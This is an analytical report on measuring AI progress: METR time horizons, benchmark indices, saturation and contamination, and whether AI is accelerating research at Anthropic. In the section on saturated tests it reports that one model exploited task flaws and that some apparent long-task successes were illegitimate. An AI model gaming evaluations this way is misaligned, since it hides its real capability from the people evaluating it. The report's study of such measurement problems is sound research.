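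The best-known recent result is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the underlying estimates as 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, which imply that *b* is about 0.56. On that curve, the model has a 91% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 14% chance at a 167-hour task, which is about a working month. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the 14% is little more than a guess.

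The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is the time people need for the task. AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and never solved another third. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so METR compares them with what a new hire or freelancer would need. Someone who knew the project well might finish much faster.

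METR uses expert estimates for tasks that lack reliable human times, which Nguyen and Fithian say make up 29% of the collection. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, all the horizons are too, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

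An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend. If METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and AI progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for o3. Later estimates mostly show faster doubling, but they depend on which models and tasks METR includes.

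| Models included | Task collection | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days (162–223) |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days (129–211) |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged, January 2026 | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged, later fit | 129 days (104–158) |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged, January 2026 | 89 days |

When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though no AI had become more capable. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The choice of starting year affects the estimate even more, and someone who picks it after seeing the chart can make the recent trend look steeper.

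Nguyen and Fithian used AI results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Metavert puts leading models at about 4 minutes in early 2024 and 15 to 30 minutes late that year, so some of the fast growth in 2024 may have come from crossing this easier range.

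That can't explain what happened afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour on the enlarged collection. Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours in April 2026, which is 4.1 doublings at roughly 100 days each, all of them outside the easy range. Given the interval for Mythos Preview, the doubling time could be anywhere from 70 to about 130 days, but even 130 days is much shorter than seven months.

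The newest results come from an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence from METR's evaluations of public models; the full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

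This lets us compare the old trend with the faster one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. A year later, the old trend's seven-month doubling time would give 16 hours, and the faster trend's 129-day doubling time would give 35 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the faster trend came much closer. The test isn't decisive, because the interval for Opus 4.5 runs up to 10.4 hours, and starting from there the old trend would reach 34 hours. The task collection also changed in between.

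In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The November figure is near the top of Cotra's original range.

None of this establishes that growth is super-exponential, which would require the doubling time to keep shrinking. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Adding the latest estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, makes growth look super-exponential. But METR has changed its tasks since 2025, and 110 days is longer than the 89 days it estimated in January for models since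 2024. In its 2025 paper, METR also tried a hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity at a finite date, but an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better.

A single increase in the growth rate, whether lasting or temporary, would also fit the record. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold since. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. On this view, companies made fast gains by rapidly expanding a kind of training they had barely used before, which doesn't require help from AI and can't continue indefinitely.

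### Extrapolating to a working month

Suppose we want to know when AI will complete 167-hour tasks half the time. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/16, or about 10.4, which takes log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings. Counting from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, this would take about 24 months at seven months per doubling, which gives April 2028, or about 12 months at 105 days per doubling, which gives April 2027.

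The uncertainty about the starting point widens this range considerably:

| Horizon in April 2026 | Doublings needed | Time at 7 months per doubling | Time at 105 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 months | 5.5 months |

The answer now ranges from 5.5 to 30 months. The estimates of the starting point and the trend aren't independent, so we can't count on a slow trend to partly offset a high starting point. If Mythos Preview really had a horizon of 55 hours, the recent trend would also be steeper than METR thought, so the highest starting point in the table should be paired with the steepest trend.

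The earliest date in the table, September 2026, has passed, and according to reports on METR's November update, the leading models have a time horizon of a work week, not a month. Growing from 40 hours in November to a working month would take 2.1 doublings. The horizon would reach that length around July 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in early 2028 if each takes seven.

All these dates are for a 50% chance of success, which is a low standard for handing over a month of work. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, which is 5.7 doublings short of a working month. METR says the 80% horizon has so far grown as fast as the 50% one. If that continues, those doublings would take about 20 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower.

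### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, is based on benchmark scores rather than on how long tasks take humans. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have taken different exams. Each AI gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with capability. The method fits all these numbers at once to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible.

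For example, suppose that on each of two benchmarks, an AI's log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), equal its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | – | 50% |

Model A's log-odds on the easy benchmark are zero, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B's log-odds are +2 on the easy benchmark and −2 on the hard one, so B is two units above A and the hard benchmark is two units above B. Model C's capability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, so C is four units above A, even though A and C have no benchmark in common.

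Linking tests like this lets the index continue after old benchmarks become too easy. However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index is harder to interpret than a length of time. A person can picture a five-hour task but not a score of 150. The zero point and unit size are also arbitrary. For example, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would predict the same results. The comparison between A and C also depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it specifically for the easy benchmark, the gap between A and C would look larger than it is.

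### Why "faster" depends on the scale

The table describes five hypothetical models on three scales. The models are released a year apart, and each has four times the time horizon of the one before. The success rates use Mythos Preview's value of *b*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Doublings since the first model | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
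| 3 | 16 hours | 4 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 hours | 6 | 90% |
| 5 | 256 hours | 8 | 97% |

Progress across these five models can accurately be described as accelerating, steady or slowing, depending on the measure. It is accelerating when measured in hours, with yearly gains of 3, 12, 48 and 192. It is steady when measured in doublings, and slowing when measured by success rate, with yearly gains of 25, 25, 15 and 7 percentage points.

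Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we need an interval scale to settle questions such as whether AI progress is accelerating. On an interval scale, each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but Lewis warns that we can't measure acceleration with scores that only rank models.

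Stretching the scale can turn steady growth into acceleration, so the argument is right about any smooth curve. It is less of a problem for comparisons between companies, because stretching the scale affects every model that reaches a given score, regardless of who made it or when it came out. Suppose one company's models improve faster after passing 150 on an index, while another's pass 150 and keep improving at the same rate. No change of scale could make both trends steady, so something about the first company must have changed.

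### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. On its chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview roughly 161 in April. At the earlier trend of about 15.5 points a year, that two-month gain would have taken about six months.

Anthropic's estimate of how much the slope had changed depended on where it placed the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, progress after it was 1.86 times as fast as before. With the break at Opus 4.6, one release later, progress was 4.28 times as fast, because so few models came after it that Mythos Preview nearly determined the new slope by itself.

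One unusually good model can't show whether the pace has changed for good. Later models can, because the possible explanations predict different scores for them:

| What happened in April 2026 | Score after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was an outlier, and later models return to the old line | 159 | 163 | 171 |
| A one-off jump, followed by the old pace | 165 | 169 | 177 |
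| A lasting pace 1.86 times the old one | 168 | 175 | 190 |

The last two rows differ by only three points after three months, a gap that a slightly different release date or choice of benchmarks could hide. After a year, they differ by 13 points.

The simplest explanation for a one-off jump is that Mythos Preview was a larger model. According to leaked information, it belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If size was the reason, the next Opus model should have shown no such jump. Anthropic announced that model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview, and it followed the earlier trend.

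Another possible explanation for the jump is that Anthropic tuned the model to the benchmarks in its index. In that case, the jump should disappear on tests made by someone else. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon rose from 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 to 17.4 for Mythos Preview. That is about half a doubling in two months, consistent with the 129-day trend, but both figures are near the limit of what METR could measure. The 80% horizon, which falls in a range with many more tasks, rose from 70 minutes to 3.1 hours. This is 1.4 doublings, or about six months of progress in two, the same as on Anthropic's index. The intervals for the two models overlap, so the agreement may be partly chance, but it makes benchmark tuning a less likely explanation for the whole jump.

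Help from AI is the explanation for the jump that would matter most for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic interviewed the people who had made the advances and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from earlier models. It didn't publish the details because it considered them research-sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more detail. If Anthropic is right, the size of the jump is not evidence that AI was already driving its own progress. Mythos Preview might still have sped up later research.

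Results from later models suggest that the pace of improvement increased as well as jumping once. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes an AECI chart that continues into the autumn, on which METR estimates growth at 1.9 times its earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Part of the estimated increase in pace could therefore come from fitting a straight line through the jump. This second fit uses few models and assumes that one whose name is withheld belongs to the Mythos family.

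### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged task collection "nearly saturated" by early 2026. The collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

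With so few long tasks, chance has a large effect. An AI often solves a given task either every time or never, so repeated attempts add little information. Suppose one model reliably solves two of five 16-hour tasks (40%) and an equally good model happens to solve three (60%). Estimated from those five tasks alone, with *b* at 0.56, the second model's horizon would be about 2.7 times as long as the first's. METR's curve also uses the shorter tasks, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

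Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the models improved faster than METR could add tasks. For Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 5 to more than 60 hours.

Another team had the same problem when estimating what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail all of them. This makes the curve fall for longer tasks, but the resulting horizon depends partly on these assumed failures.

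An index like the ECI is also less reliable near the top of a benchmark. On the log-odds scale, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. If 1% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, a model can't reliably score above 99% however capable it becomes. Saturation can therefore make progress seem to slow while models keep improving, so a lack of measured acceleration is weak evidence against an explosion.

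Cheating also makes the longest time horizons harder to measure. METR couldn't give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited flaws in the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. At 129 days per doubling, the gap between the lowest and highest figures corresponds to more than a year and a half of progress. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report in which at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

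### Clean tasks and messy work

Unlike most research, METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and have results that a program can check. METR says that AI agents did worse on messier tasks in its 2025 study, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. Reinforcement learning makes such a gap likely, because it works best where a computer can verify the answer.

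If AI's horizon on messy work were always a tenth of its horizon on clean tasks, it would be 3.3 doublings behind, or about 14 months at a doubling time of 129 days, but it would grow just as fast. If the gap were widening, clean tasks would overstate the speed of progress as well as its level. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, with very different horizons. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that the gap with real work is growing.

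METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were still rated "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless a model could clear the bar without designing a useful evaluation.

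This is progress on a skill that AI research needs, but two ratings a year apart don't give a growth rate. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A laboratory could therefore have models that complete month-long programming tasks without anyone knowing how quickly the models are improving at choosing what to work on.

### Tests that leak into training data

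The internet text that developers train language models on may include benchmark questions and their solutions. A model that has seen the answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. The effect on a trend can be large. Suppose a fifth of the tasks at every length leak, and a model with Mythos Preview's success curve now solves every leaked task. Its overall success rate is then 50% at the length where it solves 37.5% of the other tasks, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. That length is about 33 hours, rather than the 17.4 hours without leaks, which would look like four months of progress at the 129-day rate.

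Newer models train on more recent text, so their training data is more likely to contain a benchmark's answers than that of models released before the benchmark existed. This makes the trend look too steep, whereas a leak that affected every model equally wouldn't change it much. If the answers spread online all at once, the next generation of models would appear to jump in capability.

METR reduces this risk by keeping some tasks private, and when it tests openly available models, it uses only providers that don't store the data. Developers of a public benchmark can't keep its questions private, but they can write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores. If a model does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, at least part of its apparent progress came from leaked questions.

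## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

A steeper benchmark trend shows that models are improving faster, but not why. To find out whether AI is the cause, researchers have to look at how work inside AI companies has changed. They need to distinguish uplift from acceleration. Uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work because they use AI. Acceleration is how many times faster capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. A large uplift can produce a small acceleration, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and ideas get harder to find.

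Six measures are in use, listed here from the weakest evidence of acceleration to the strongest:

1. the share of code that AI writes
2. the amount of code each engineer produces
3. what staff say about their own productivity
4. controlled trials with and without AI
5. tests of how well AI chooses the next step in a research project
6. the pace at which models' capabilities improve

This order reflects how closely each measure tracks AI progress. The controlled trials have the strongest method, but they don't come first because they cover ordinary programming by people outside the AI companies.

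### Counting code

Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Such a share can be high even if engineers become only slightly more productive. If typing code takes up a tenth of an engineer's day and AI takes over all of it, AI's share of the code rises to 100%, but the engineer gets only about 11% more done. AI also makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code.

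Code per engineer is a slightly better measure, because it rises only if more code gets finished. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

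Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise would imply if a new line of code were worth as much as an old one. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding and their other work matter equally:

> research output = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

If code rises eightfold and the other work doesn't change, output rises by √8, or 2.83-fold. The result changes surprisingly little if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster, so an eightfold rise in code would mean AI had made coding at least 23 times faster, which would free many hours for other work. If they are very good substitutes, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so AI would only have to make it about four times faster for the same rise.

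The weak point is the assumption about the value of each line. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by the central figure of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might be of very low value. Adjusting for both leaves a 2.7-fold rise and an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa settles on an uplift of roughly 2.5 for coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree.

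### Asking the staff

Anthropic's employees have reported increasingly large gains. *Wunan's Shortform* discusses an earlier survey of heavy users, in which the median self-reported uplift was 2 and the mean was over 3. By June 2026, the median estimate was about four times the output. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October, staff used emoji reactions to vote in informal Slack polls, and on average said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

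These numbers don't form a trend, because the questions and the people answering them differed. It is also unclear what respondents mean by "4x". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict definition. AI gives a fourfold uplift if Anthropic would be indifferent between having the AI and going without it but having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings, thinking and writing, in each hour. Redwood Research considered an uplift that large very unlikely at the time and guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55x.

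People can easily report a large speed-up from AI when the overall gain is small. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, a tenfold speed-up on that task. If the chart was worth only an hour of the engineer's time, nobody would have built it by hand, and the company has gained almost nothing.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised a staff survey that the company had used to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. METR thought the results were almost uninformative about that risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR's earlier research had shown that people are badly calibrated on such questions. METR agreed that the risk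 was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. It added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, not on a poll of staff. The percentage can rise without any existing work getting done sooner, because every extra experiment that AI runs adds to its share of the work, whether or not the result is useful. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

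### Trials and tests of judgement

A controlled trial doesn't rely on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

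The trial is strong evidence against trusting self-reports, but weak evidence about AI companies in late 2026, because the tools dated from early 2025, some participants had little practice with them, and people who know a project well benefit less from help.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) estimates that developers who returned from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was only 4% less. Many participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the newer trial likely underestimated the effect. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

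Companies can also test models directly on research tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic regularly asks new models to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. This is a large improvement in ability, but the original code must have been far from efficient to allow a 52-fold speedup, and code that is already efficient has much less room to improve.

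Coding skill doesn't help much if a laboratory runs the wrong experiments, so Anthropic also tested research judgement. It compared the next step a model proposed in a project with the step the human researcher had taken. In its June report, the share of cases in which the model's step was rated better rose from 51%, about level with the researcher, to 64%, which means it was rated better almost twice as often as it was rated worse.

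This comes much closer to what limits AI research than counting code does. But a rating is only an opinion about which step looks better. To check it, someone would have to carry out both steps and compare the results. The percentage also leaves out how much better the preferred steps are. Choosing a slightly better step 64% of the time could matter less than choosing the worse one in a few decisions about which model to train next.

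### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct measure is how fast a company's models improve, including models it hasn't released. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't try the unreleased models, but they saw the models' scores and the dates when most employees got access. Those dates show progress that a chart of public releases would show later or not at all.

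METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

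| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it couldn't publish | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how task difficulty is distributed. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Saturated benchmarks add further uncertainty.

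Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single step up at Mythos Preview and no change in pace afterwards. Adding recent internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimate from Anthropic's earlier 1.7 to about 1.9.

The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's own baseline was unusually slow. Todd raised a similar possibility in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that Anthropic had lagged on the Epoch index and might just have caught up. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the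 better guide to real ability.

The same figure is indirect evidence about companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If every leading company had doubled its pace, combining their models should give a figure closer to 2 than to 1.4, unless benchmark tuning distorts the comparison. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to internal coding has risen 100-fold. This shows how heavily its researchers use AI, but not how much faster its models improve as a result.

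### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was much less inclined to credit AI with starting the acceleration in late 2025, and thought other factors had probably played a large part then.

The first alternative explanation to check was that training compute had started growing faster. Growth alone couldn't explain the faster pace, because compute had also been growing throughout the earlier period. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth was not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports.

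Staff growth is harder to rule out. One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR called its own 80% figure substantially uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high because it gives AI the credit for extra experiments. The compute that researchers use for experiments is separate from the compute that trains the finished models, so it could have grown faster even though training compute didn't. Anthropic also had a good reason to expand it, because researchers who produce ideas faster need more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses an equation for software progress from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

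> software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies labour and Anthropic increases experiment compute by the same factor. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined gain, measured in doublings, and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% covers both labour and compute, AI labour contributes 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. Tadepalli's estimate is also below half.

An acceleration that depended on buying more compute would be weaker evidence that AI research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware, as a software intelligence explosion requires. In explaining why Anthropic sped up, though, it is reasonable to credit AI for the compute too, on the grounds that it made the extra experiments worth running.

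So far, AI has also contributed mostly by helping human researchers. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described early signs that this might change soon.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check.

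Enough of the AECI results are public for outsiders to refit the curve and debate it, but they can't reconstruct the 80% figure at all. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to trust METR on this. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, which is a reason to value the criticism it did publish.

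### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to this.

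The other concerns the pace of progress, and has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year.
- The baseline is both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continued, it would probably produce still more acceleration.

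The policy explicitly treats doubling researchers' productivity as a different matter. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that the acceleration was below 2x, but it had become less sure of this, partly because its most concrete tests were saturating. The private version of its report gave a central estimate of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x.

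METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. One leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

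By November, the disagreement was about the autumn's progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Well short of a doubling due to AI |
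| August | Anthropic, in public | Significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| Late September | Anthropic | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 November | Anthropic | May meet the threshold imminently |
| 5 November | METR | Plausible that the July models had already crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 has probably not met it |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Met, based on expected progress |

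The last two rows are compatible because the first is about one model and the second, from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic told investors that it based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It didn't specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

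It makes sense for a safety rule to count forecasts, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted that it had recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is poor evidence that AI has already doubled the pace of progress, especially when outsiders can't see the data behind it.

Whether the doubling has already happened depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, as in METR's central figures, that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18 times as fast as before. Current progress is therefore 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives just over 2. So Anthropic could have doubled its earlier pace without yet being twice as fast as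 it would be without AI, and its policy uses both comparisons. The published figures are not enough to determine whether the company has reached the doubling.

### From acceleration to uplift

Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress and works backwards in three steps to how much AI must be helping each researcher. Each step relies on a different assumption.

1. **From overall progress to algorithmic progress.** Capabilities depend on algorithms and training compute together. Suppose training compute used to supply half of the growth and still grows at the same rate. To double the total, algorithms must now supply three times as much growth as before. If compute used to supply only a third, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens the range to 2–3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
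2. **From algorithmic progress to labour.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each, and that experiment compute hasn't grown faster than before. Labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4–9 times.
3. **From the initial uplift to today's.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. The uplift from AI must therefore keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, it may have reached about 10.

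A tenfold uplift here means that researchers get ten days of work done in a day. This is more useful than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team duplicates effort and has to coordinate.

The first step is the most secure, since METR checked that training compute had not grown faster, but the second is much less so. Using Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 changes the range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, the calculation can fail entirely. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, unlimited labour could only double algorithmic progress, so no uplift would produce the 2.5-fold or threefold speed-up of the first step.

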